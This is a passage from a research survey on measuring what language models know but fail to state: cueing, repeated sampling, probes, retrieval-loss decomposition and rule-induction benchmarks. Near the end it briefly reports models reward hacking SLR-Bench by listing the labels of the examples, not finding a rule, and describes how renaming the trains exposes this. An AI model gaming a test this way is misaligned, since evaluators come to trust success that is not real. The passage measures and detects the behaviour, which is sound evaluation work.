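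Calderon and colleagues chose the asymmetry deliberately. They argue that one success is enough to show that a model has stored a fact, but that robust knowledge should not depend on the wording or direction of a question. This standard is sensible for someone who needs reliable answers, but less suitable for comparing how much is lost in storage with how much is lost in recall. The team also tried pass marks other than 0.5, up to 0.99, and reached the same conclusions, but every version still required one success in two for storage and four in four for robust knowledge. Comparing success rates on single prompts would remove the imbalance.

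The passage could also inflate the encoding figures by helping a model guess, since its median length of 100 words leaves room for many clues. The passage never contains the answer, and the selection process was meant to reject facts that are easy to guess, such as the country of an airline "based in Johannesburg". Gemma 3 1B got only 14% of the facts right with the same passages, so they do not make the answers obvious. A larger model may still guess better from the same clues. Testing models on passages about events after their training cutoff would measure this directly, because any right completion would have to be a guess.

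Faulty questions have the opposite effect, since one bad question in four is enough to make a stored fact look like a recall failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the tested models, generated the questions and graded the answers. The team checked by hand all 237 facts for which four leading models had failed the same question, and removed 43. In another sample of 50 facts that three of the four models had answered wrongly, they found three errors. Faulty questions can therefore explain only a small part of the failures. Grading errors seem to matter even less, as a grader based on GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of a sample of answers.

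### Supplying the first token of the answer

A hint much smaller than a passage can also reveal a stored fact. People with a word on the tip of their tongue often recall it when they hear its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried a similar cue on language models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, though they treat the parallel with human memory only as an analogy.

First-Token Cueing starts the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and lets the model continue. The token might be a letter, part of a word or a whole word. Because the experimenter must already know the answer, the method can diagnose errors but not correct them in ordinary use.

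The team tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English quiz questions. The main results leave out single-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors. For 13 of the 16 models, the share was between 40% and 50%, and the three with lower shares had answered the fewest questions correctly without a cue. The cue also made some right answers wrong. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, made 3,058 errors on 12,253 questions. The cue corrected 47% of those errors, or about 1,430, and turned 4% of the right answers, or about 390, into wrong ones.

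Another language model graded the answers, and it agreed with an author's hand grading on 93% of 200 replies. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the model had rejected a right answer, and most of those answers were given with a cue. The grader therefore seems to have been biased against replies that began correctly, rather than in their favour.

The team also tried cues that should not help:

| Start of the reply | Models | Effect on accuracy |
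|---|---|---|
| A random token | All 16 | Falls by 23 points on average |
| A plausible but wrong token, from among the model's own likely choices | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Falls by 7 to 15 points |
| "Given the question, my answer is:" | Llama 3.1 8B | Changes by less than 1 point |

These controls show that starting the reply for the model does not help in itself. The model may still not have stored the answer, because someone who is guessing also does better with the right first letter and worse with a wrong one.

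### How much the token gives away

Sok and colleagues give an example of the problem. A person told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without knowing the fact.

Giving the model the right first token as a cue adds log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token beforehand. If the token ranks below the model's thousandth choice, *p* is less than one in a thousand, so the cue supplies about 10 bits or more, which exceeds the 8.5 bits needed to specify a birthday.

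| Rank of the right first token | Share corrected by the cue | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 2–5 | 65.5% | 21.6% |
| 6–50 | 50.7% | 30.0% |
| 51–1,000 | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Below 1,000 | 30.3% | 13.6% |

These figures are averages over the 16 models. The errors in the second row are the most likely to be failed recall, because the right start was already among the model's first few choices and the cue corrected about two thirds of them. But the model may have been guessing and given several plausible starts similar probabilities. In the last row, the model must have given the right start a very low probability, and a correction could come largely from the information in the cue.

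Results in other languages confirm that this information matters. The cue improved every model's accuracy in all seven languages tested, but it helped less where the first token covers less of the answer. In Russian, the first token is often a single letter. Without the cue, Gemma 3 27B was nearly as accurate in Russian (38%) as in English (43%), but the cue added only 7 percentage points in Russian, compared with 20 in English.

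To test whether the cue does more than narrow the options, the team counted how many quiz answers share each first token. They compared the cue with the best result Llama 3.1 8B and 70B could reach from starts to which the models themselves gave high probability. On questions where none of those starts led toward the right answer, the cue was about 8 points better if its token belonged to only one answer, and 10 to 16 points better if 2 to 20 answers shared it. If the cue worked only by giving the answer away, it should have helped most when the token was unique.

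This evidence is weaker than it seems because the question also narrows the options. Many quiz answers may start with "Par", but few of them are Olympic host cities. The cue's advantage also almost disappeared when 21 or more answers shared the token.

### Recognizing a correct start

A better test compares two cues that narrow the options about equally. Sok and colleagues paired questions that had the same type of answer, such as a person or a place. For each question, they prompted the model with the first token of the correct answer and the first token of the partner question's answer in turn. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices. For the main comparison, they also used only pairs of tokens to which the model had initially assigned similar probabilities. A model with no knowledge of the answer should then respond similarly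 to both tokens.

A model counted as more confident when it concentrated its probability on a few next tokens instead of spreading it over many. The four models tested continued the correct start more confidently on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With more than 1,400 questions per model, the difference is too large to be due to chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, choosing whichever start the model continued more confidently raised the share of exactly correct answers from 15% to 25%. The share was 30% when the model always received the right start.

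A preference of this size could reflect partial knowledge. A model might not know which French city hosted an event but know that the city was French, and so complete "Paris" from its opening letters more confidently than "London". Sorting the answers into finer types, such as cities and countries, reduced the effect only slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, but nobody checked the labels by hand, and a question can hint at many differences even between cities. The test therefore shows that models have some relevant knowledge they do not use, but not that they have stored the complete fact each time.

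The model also can't easily use this knowledge on its own. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B completed an answer starting with each of 36 characters (A to Z and 0 to 9). At least one of the 36 answers was right on 64% of questions. But when the team picked the answer with the highest total probability under the model, accuracy rose only from 50% to 52%.

On questions where the model had chosen a wrong first character, it was more confident continuing from the right character than from a typical alternative 83% of the time, but more confident than when continuing from its own wrong choice only 40% of the time. So even when the right answer is among the candidates, the model is usually more confident in its mistake.

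### Two tests of the same Gemma models

Both studies tested four sizes of Gemma 3, so their estimates of how many errors involve stored facts can be compared. The WikiProfile estimate is the share of facts that a model had encoded, among those it could not state correctly without thinking. The First-Token Cueing estimate is the share of errors that the cue corrected.

| | Unknown facts that the model had encoded | Errors corrected by the first token |
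|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 36% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 45% |

The tests use different questions, and WikiProfile counts a fact as unknown after one failure in four, so the figures need not match. For the 1B model, the one-token cue corrected more than twice the share of errors that WikiProfile would attribute to failed recall. This suggests that the model guessed some of the answers from the token, though the quiz questions may also concern better-known facts, which a small model is more likely to have stored. For the 27B model, the cue corrected a smaller share than WikiProfile would attribute to failed recall. One token may often be too little to bring back a stored fact, while a whole passage offers many more cues and also makes guessing easier.

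Sok and colleagues report a more direct link between the two tests. They had Llama 3.1 8B and 70B reason through each question 16 times and counted an error as recoverable if any of the 16 answers was right. For the 8B model, 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected were recoverable, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. They mistakenly describe success in 16 reasoned attempts as the criterion that Calderon and colleagues use for encoded facts. WikiProfile measures encoding with the passage prompts and without thinking, to keep inference out. The overlap shows that both methods tend to correct the same errors, but a reasoned answer can also come from inference or a lucky guess.

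First-Token Cueing is therefore a partial check on WikiProfile by a separate team, not a replication. It covers only open models that are older and weaker than GPT-5 or Gemini 3, and developers have released newer models since both teams chose which ones to test. Repeating WikiProfile would be affordable, at about $500 for a full profile of a leading model.

### Facts more obscure than those in Wikipedia

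The claim that leading models have stored nearly everything applies only to the facts in WikiProfile. The team chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that even small models would have something to recall. They took the facts from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles, which developers usually include in training data, and dropped any fact for which a search-assisted model could not settle on one clear answer. Even the "rare" facts are about subjects with their own Wikipedia page.

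Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, included much more obscure facts. The 1,400 questions span seven levels of difficulty, from general knowledge to the founding years of little-known institutions and the work of rarely cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

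Li treats these scores as a measure of storage, but they count only right answers, so a larger model might also score higher because it recalls more of what it has stored, as the larger Gemma models did. Models that use only part of their weights for each token help separate the two explanations. The total number of weights, which limits how much these models can store, explained 67% of the variation in their accuracy. The number active at once, which limits how much they compute per token, explained 41%. This favours storage as the main constraint on obscure facts, although total weights leave about a third of the variation unexplained.

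The two studies also lead to different expectations about progress. Calderon and colleagues expect future gains to come more from better use of what models already store than from larger models. If better training had already brought such gains for obscure facts, newer models should answer questions about those facts more accurately than older models of the same size. Li detected no such improvement among 100 open models with known release dates.

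## Evidence from repeated sampling and from a model's internal states

The passages in WikiProfile and the cues used by Sok and colleagues reveal stored facts by changing the prompt. Researchers can also look for stored facts without changing the question, either by asking it hundreds of times and checking whether any of the answers is right, or by examining the numbers inside the network while it processes the question.

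### What a long run of failures rules out

If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers average this figure over a set of problems. They usually draw *n* samples per problem, count the *c* right ones and calculate the chance that *k* of the samples, picked at random, include a right one. *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the estimate as

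1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Two right answers among 256 samples, for example, give an estimated pass@64 of 44%.

Many failed attempts in a row don't prove that a model lacks a capability. After 256 failures, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is below about 1.2%. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) describes an image-generation model that failed on 20 prompts in 128 tries each, although a further-trained version solved them. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved ten of the 20.

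More attempts cannot, in principle, settle whether a problem is out of a language model's reach, because the model gives every possible text some probability, however small. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that, as *k* grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of problems with any chance of success. Many experiments also discard the least likely tokens at each step, which can rule out a right answer to which the model itself gives some probability. A claim that a problem is out of reach therefore has to state the number of attempts and the sampling settings.

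A correct answer among many samples can also be luck. On a question with four options, eight random guesses include the right one 90% of the time. Someone who guesses a birthday at random 256 times gets it right about half the time. Answers in the AIME, a US math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns of such accidental successes when there are few possible answers. Code that must pass a set of tests is much harder to get right by luck.

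Reading a model's reasoning helps to rule out lucky guesses. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the reasoning for 25 school mathematics problems that a base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one right answer came with correct reasoning.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

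Yue and colleagues used repeated sampling to study how reasoning models improve. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This raises accuracy on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether the model learns to solve new problems or becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

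The team compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small *k*, but the base models overtook them as *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. In another run, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

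An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model far more useful for a single attempt, but the model lost a rare solution. *Beyond Pass@k* suggests reporting the share of problems a model solves with at least a chosen reliability. At a threshold of 50%, the model solves neither problem before training and one afterwards.

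Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the reasoning paths that the trained models use. Their results on which problems the models solved support this better than their direct comparison of the reasoning, which used responses to only two AIME problems. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did consistently raise pass@k above the base model's.

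Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reaches a similar conclusion by splitting the gain in first-attempt accuracy into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering before the allowed number of tokens runs out, and reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the gain from solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts, despite finishing each one, minus the reverse cases. Across 20 trained models, reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

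Finishing an answer mattered most when the token limit was tight. On problems selected because the trained models did better within about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the models they were trained from scored 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the latter scored 80%. Failure within a short limit is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. But all 20 trained models started from versions that already wrote long reasoning, which many had learned by distillation, so they may have had less left to learn.

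In other experiments, training really did expand the set of problems a model could solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of 300 problems, compared with 85.7% for its starting version. It solved 33 problems that the starting version did not, and missed one that the starting version solved. The trained model also solved more problems with eight attempts at each than the starting version did with 256.

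*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled what the pretraining data contained. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining, not on tasks that pretraining already covered or on much harder ones.

The main dispute seems to be whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine known skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that it produced new combinations when a model already had the component skills, and that the starting model did not match the trained one even with 512 attempts. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that component skills were not enough. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts after fine-tuning on two-part problems, but brought no improvement without any two-part examples. In *OMEGA* (2025), training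 strengthened separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) replaced about 4% of a base model's tokens with the trained model's choices and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Suppose a solution depends on ten such choices and the base model makes each one correctly 20% of the time. It would succeed about once in ten million attempts. If training raised the rate for each choice to 90%, the model would succeed 35% of the time. The base model could already make each choice correctly, but no realistic amount of sampling would have produced the whole solution.

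Reinforcement learning on this problem alone would also fail, because the model would almost never receive a reward. In a small experiment, Yang found that the model's success rate on a problem rose only after one of its samples had succeeded. Training first on easier problems that need some of the same choices could make rewards frequent enough for the model to learn, which may be why results on combined skills depend so much on earlier training.

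*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to pass@k and counts an attempt only if its answer and reasoning are both correct. The paper argues that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning even when training checks only the answer. Its objection to pass@k weakens conclusions drawn from answers alone, but it does not explain the programming results of Yue and colleagues, because few programs pass their tests by luck.

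The released mathematics models appear to have improved mostly by solving problems more reliably and finishing their answers more often. Narrower experiments show that training can also enable a model to solve problems it previously could not solve in any practical number of attempts. The first result matters more for diagnosis because it implies that many first-attempt failures are not due to a lack of capability.

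### Reading an answer from the network

Repeated sampling can only find answers that a model produces. Researchers can also look for information in its hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors. To build one, a researcher records the hidden state *h* for many question–answer pairs, labels each answer right or wrong, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

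P(answer is right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

matches the labels as closely as possible. The language model's own weights do not change. If the probe works on questions it was not trained on, the hidden states contain information about which answers are right.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to look for facts that a model holds but does not state. It defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one scores higher. The score can be external, such as the probability that the model generates an answer, or it can come from a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than every external score.

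One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two right and four wrong answers, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B's generation probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, and "BMW" had by far the highest probability. The probe ranked the right answer higher in all eight, even though "Volvo Buses" did not appear in any of the model's 1,000 samples.

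The team asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the right answer if it was missing. On average, the probe's score for knowledge was 40% higher than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had not generated it in any of the 1,000 samples. The share fell to 7.2% when the count also required that no other wording of the right answer had appeared and that the right answer's probability was below 1%.

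So 1,000 wrong answers do not prove that a fact is absent from the weights, although a model that fails every time usually does not know the fact. All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions, and the strict cases make up only about one in eight of these. Using the probe to choose among the samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the team added the missing right answers to the candidates, but a user could not do this without already knowing them.

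### What else a probe might learn

A probe has its own weights, so it could learn the answers instead of finding them in the model. Gekhman and colleagues therefore made sure that the probe's training data did not reveal the test facts. They also trained it mostly on questions the model could already answer, so that it would learn how the model represents a right answer, not the facts themselves. The probe is therefore unlikely to have memorized the answers, but it could still pick up cues in their wording, for instance if wrong answers tend to be longer.

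Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that when models wrote free-form answers, a classifier using only ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on new data. This weakens many earlier claims about hidden knowledge. *Inside-Out* is less affected because it compares answers to the same question, which removes cues that depend on the question alone, but cues in the answers could remain.

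In a stricter test, Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, 1,200 logical conclusions, half of which followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe of its internal states, trained on other logical structures, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. A measure of word overlap reached 0.76, and a separate text-encoding network reached 0.64. The probe still reached 0.90 when valid and invalid conclusions used nearly the same words in a different order.

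The model's own output already contained most of this information. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.89 without any probe. The difference was larger for valid conclusions, but it favoured "yes" in every case. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%, and four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe added only 0.008 to the AUROC of the output scores. When a model's answers are at chance, Villuri and colleagues therefore distinguish three cases:

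| Output scores | Probe | Interpretation | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Informative | The threshold is in the wrong place | Moving the threshold or adding examples |
| Near chance | Informative | The information does not reach the output | A method that uses the hidden states |
| Near chance | Near chance | The probe finds no such information | Neither of these repairs |

In a test of the last case, the model had to follow a path on a grid and judge whether a proposed final position was correct. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so a position alone did not reveal whether it was correct. On long paths, the output scores reached 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which suggests that the model had not worked out the position. A more complex probe might have found something that the simple one missed.

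Several other controls address the same objection. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses questions with deliberately misleading wording. Probes correctly identified the kind of capability a question required 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that saw only the text. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares a probe on a model's own hidden states with probes on other models' states. If another model's states predict the first model's errors equally well, the signal may only show that the question is hard. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains separate probes for the right answer and the answer the model chooses, because a single probe could confuse the two.

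### Near misses among factual errors

Even a well-controlled probe does not show that a model uses the information the probe finds. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, tested whether models use such information by changing their hidden states. Four open models answered 2,256 factual questions with 62 possible answers, such as countries and sports. For each model, Rana calculated each answer's centroid by averaging the hidden states for the questions that received that answer. Moving the hidden states of wrongly answered questions from the wrong answer's centroid to the right answer's, late in the network, corrected 83% to 97% of errors, compared with 2% to 4% for random moves of the same size.

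A change so close to the output could simply write the answer into the state. Rana considers the timing stronger evidence. In each model, the answer becomes readable from the hidden state within a single layer, between about halfway and two thirds of the way through. Moves made before that layer corrected at most 1% of errors.

The study also divides wrong answers into near misses and gaps. In a near miss, the model answers the open question wrongly but picks the right option when it sees four. Because one success could be luck, Rana presented the options in four orders and required at least three right choices. If a model guesses anew each time, it passes with probability

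4 × 0.25³ × 0.75 + 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.05

By this test, 60% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors were near misses. The share was a little lower for Gemma 2 9B (52%) and Qwen2.5 7B (54%). For Llama 3.2 1B it was only 6%, close to the 5% expected by chance.

The 5% holds only if the guesses are independent. A model that always picks the same letter never passes, because the right option occupies each position once. A model with no knowledge of the answer that always picks the same option wherever it appears, perhaps because the name is more familiar, passes 25% of the time. Even if every gap had this 25% chance of passing, about 47% of the errors in Llama 3.1 8B would still be near misses. Partial knowledge could account for some of these, since a model that has learned only that a person came from South America can rule out three European countries.

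To test whether hidden states differ between near misses and gaps, Rana ranked the centroids by their distance from the state at the layer where the answer becomes readable. The right answer's centroid typically ranked first or second in near misses and fourth to eighth in gaps. Its rank separated the two kinds of error with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82. The AUROC for the 1B model was 0.82, so its few near misses were probably not all luck.

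The right answer's rank among the model's output probabilities worked about as well, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.82, so access to the hidden states brought no clear advantage. Both measures require knowing the right answer. The model's confidence in its own reply can be measured without knowing it, but had an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.66, so confidence in a wrong answer is a poor guide to whether the model nearly gave the right one.

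### When a line of reasoning becomes unrecoverable

In longer reasoning, a model may start well and then make a mistake from which it does not recover. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used sampling to locate this mistake. They took wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and cut each one off at several steps. They then had the model continue from each cut 4 to 16 times and recorded how often it reached the right answer.

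A single low share does not make a solution unrecoverable, because the model may correct itself later. The team therefore took the highest share at the current step or any later one and called the solution unrecoverable once this value fell to 10% or less. This gives three kinds of failure:

- The solution is unrecoverable from the start, before the model has written anything.
- The solution is recoverable at first, but a later step ends this.
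- The solution is recoverable at every step tested, although this attempt ended wrongly.

Failures from the start were the most common type in both models and made up more than half of the total. Subhnil and colleagues call them capability gaps, but the label means only that almost none of the sampled continuations succeeded. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of failing eight times in a row. A continuation can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

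The team then tested whether probes could replace this sampling, which takes a lot of compute. One probe, trained to predict whether the final answer was right, had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only features of the written text, such as the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The difference was smaller than the 0.05 that the team had set in advance as evidence of useful information in the hidden states.

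Among wrong solutions from the 8B model, this probe gave at least a 50% chance of being right to 81% of those that became unrecoverable midway and 47% of those that stayed recoverable. It was still well calibrated overall because wrong solutions were a minority. A second probe, trained on the share of continuations that succeeded, gave lower scores to the solutions that became unrecoverable than to those that stayed recoverable. Both probes read the same hidden states, so how a probe is trained can determine which kind of failure looks more confident.

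No single probe located the decisive step better than a rule based only on length. The step usually came about 70% to 75% of the way through a solution, so the rule picks the point at a fixed fraction of each solution's length. In the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs, although an average of five such probes did under one of two training settings. The hidden states may still contain the information, since the labels come from few continuations and are noisy, and the team read some of the states at the wrong position in the text.

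A search that samples continuations from selected points came within two places of the right step in 80.4% of cases, checking an average of 6.6 points per solution. This figure is not comparable with the probes' results because the search used the same success rates that defined the right step.

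## Tests that put everything needed in the prompt

Putting the missing information in the prompt and asking again is a more direct test than sampling or probing. For a factual question, the prompt must include the right document, and for a rule, enough examples to exclude every alternative. If the error disappears, the model could use the information but lacked it because of a gap in coverage, storage, recall or search. If the error remains, the model used the information incorrectly.

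### Locating the loss by subtraction

Agents are models that carry out long tasks with tools, and many keep records of earlier work outside the model. Goyal and Ray (2026) measured where such records lose information in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. Names and answers were random codes, so a model could not know the answers from training or guess them. Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, answered the questions.

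One system cut each history into passages of about 512 characters and gave the model the eight that best matched the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In another system, a model condensed the history into notes. Goyal and Ray compared accuracy under three conditions:

- In normal reading, the model gets whatever the system finds.
- With stored evidence, it gets exactly the stored items that contain the answer.
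- With raw evidence, it gets the original event from the history, but not the rest of the history.

Each loss is a difference between two accuracies:

retrieval loss = stored − normal

construction loss = raw − stored

reader loss = 1 − raw

The three losses add up to 1 − normal, the total error, because the terms in the middle cancel.

| | RAG | Model-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval loss | 0.364 | 0.036 |
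| Construction loss | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| Reader loss | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Total loss | 0.450 | 0.584 |

Search failures therefore account for about 81% of the loss in the RAG system. This is consistent with another measurement, in which the search delivered the necessary evidence about 60% of the time. The models answered 91.4% of questions correctly when they had that evidence. If they never succeeded without it, their accuracy would be 0.60 × 0.914, or about 0.55, which is what Goyal and Ray measured in normal reading.

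Most of the information loss happened when the models wrote the notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the required evidence and Llama's kept 65%. Rewriting the notes later could not recover facts they had left out.

The 81% applies to a simple search system that ranked the passages only once, and a better one would lose less. The reader loss is a remainder, so it also includes any difficulty that the artificial prompt creates. That difficulty can be serious. For a third type of record, a database of short claims, the models did worse with the isolated correct entries than in normal reading. That would have made the retrieval loss negative, so Goyal and Ray left this format out of the calculation.

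### Search agents that miss the evidence

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, made a similar distinction for six agents that search many times before answering. The agents had 830 questions to answer from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, human annotators had marked the documents from which a reader could derive the answer, 2.9 on average. Liu and colleagues call a failure a retrieval gap if the agent found none of the marked documents, and a utilization gap if it found at least one.

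Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the failures in five of the six agents. In the sixth, Kimi K2.6, 52% of the failures were utilization gaps. These figures include runs that ended without an answer. When Liu and colleagues counted only finished runs, the share of retrieval gaps for Tongyi DeepResearch fell from 57% to 39%, so they were a majority of that agent's failures only when unfinished runs were included.

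The team then removed the search tools and gave GPT-4o the relevant documents directly. It answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 59.5% for the six agents. The 28-point gain can't be attributed entirely to better retrieval, because a different model read the documents. GPT-4o is also older than the agents, so a newer model might have correctly answered some of the 12.5% that GPT-4o got wrong.

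Another comparison keeps the reader the same. On 366 questions, some agents found a marked document and others did not. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others only 2.2%. The agents evidently could not answer these questions from their weights. But the better searchers may also have been better readers, so this difference does not isolate the effect of the documents either.

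Some utilization gaps are partly search failures. In 43% of gpt-oss-120b's utilization gaps, the agent had found only some of the marked documents and may still have lacked a fact it needed. Kimi K2.6 had found all the marked documents in 71% of its gaps. Liu and colleagues attribute up to a fifth of an agent's wrong answers to formatting, because the text of those answers closely resembled the right answer. But their measure compares characters, so it would also count "1987" as a badly formatted "1988".

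The model can also cause a search failure. All six agents used the same search engine, yet the average share of marked documents they found ranged from 52% to 79%, so the difference came from their queries. One question gave several clues to Idaho, and the correct answer was the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, chose the Indian state of Uttarakhand instead and answered with a Himalayan bird. Supplying the right documents might correct this answer, even though the error began with the misread clue.

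### Examples that determine the rule

Tests that supply documents measure whether a model can use a fact, while *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it can find a rule when the prompt contains enough examples to determine it. Each rule changes or deletes a letter in a string, depending on nearby letters. The rules belong to three of the simplest classes that linguists and computer scientists have defined for such changes.

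The rule "*a* becomes *b* after a *b*" can give different results for the string *baa* in different classes of function. In an input strictly local function, the change depends on the original string, where only the first *a* follows a *b*, so the result is *bba*. In a left output strictly local function, the change depends on the output so far. Once the first *a* has become *b*, the second *a* also follows a *b*, so the result is *bbb*. The third class works like the second but reads from right to left.

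The prompt states the function's class, the alphabet and the window size, which is the number of letters that matter at each position. For the first class, examples of every string up to the length of the window are then enough to identify the function. That takes six strings for two letters and a window of two, and 340 for four letters and a window of four. Known algorithms can find the function from such examples in polynomial time. Hua and colleagues prefer that models not use these algorithms, so the scores do not measure what a model could do by writing and running a program.

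In one of the harder settings, each function had three rules, with four letters and a window of four. The prompt held twice the minimum number of examples. A model passed on a function only if its rules reproduced every example. Five of the six models never passed. The sixth, OpenAI's o3-mini, passed on one function in ten in each of the first two classes and three in ten in the last.

A single missing or false rule can fail a whole set, so these scores leave out much partial success. In the first class, o3-mini recovered 73% of the true rules, and 60% of the rules it proposed were right. The overall score also depends on how one weights the settings. On the benchmark's leaderboard, o3-mini's pass rate was 5.7% under a weighting that strongly favours the largest problems and 33.9% under a milder one.

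When Hua and colleagues added distinct examples until the prompt had four or five times the minimum number, the average pass rate fell almost to zero. It fell much less when they lengthened the prompt by repeating the minimal set instead, so length alone does not explain the decline.

The models' performance apparently declined because they had trouble keeping track of many different examples at once, even though the extra examples added no information that an ideal learner would need. The scoring does not easily explain the decline. More examples give a set of rules more chances to fail, but the minimal set of examples should already expose any wrong answer from the stated class. A missing class of rules also seems an unlikely cause, because in theory a learner without the right class settles on the nearest wrong rule and its error levels off.

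More examples do help on other tasks. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to infer a hidden change to the rules of mathematics and answer questions using the changed rules. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 18.9% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 73.3% | 61.4% | 5.0% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 64.3% | 8.0% |
| 512 | 87.2% | 65.2% | 1.8% |

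GPT-5 kept improving, GPT-5-nano gained little after the first eight examples, and the smallest model got worse at the end. The task is also less strict than InductionBench, because a model can answer many questions correctly without stating a complete set of rules.

### Newer models on a similar test

The models tested on InductionBench date from early 2025 or before. *SLR* (2025) introduced a similar test, SLR-Bench, which has results for newer models. A model sees labelled examples, such as trains that do or do not travel east, and writes a logical rule that explains the labels, for instance that eastbound trains have a red car. The test has 250 tasks at each of four difficulty levels, and each model gets one attempt per task.

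Some models list the label of each example (train 1 is eastbound, train 2 is not) instead of finding a rule. Such a list reproduces every label in the prompt. The *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* detects these shortcuts by renaming the trains, after which only a real rule still works. The table shows results for the hardest level.

| | Correct rules | Shortcuts, out of 250 tasks |
|---|---|---|
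| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 54% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
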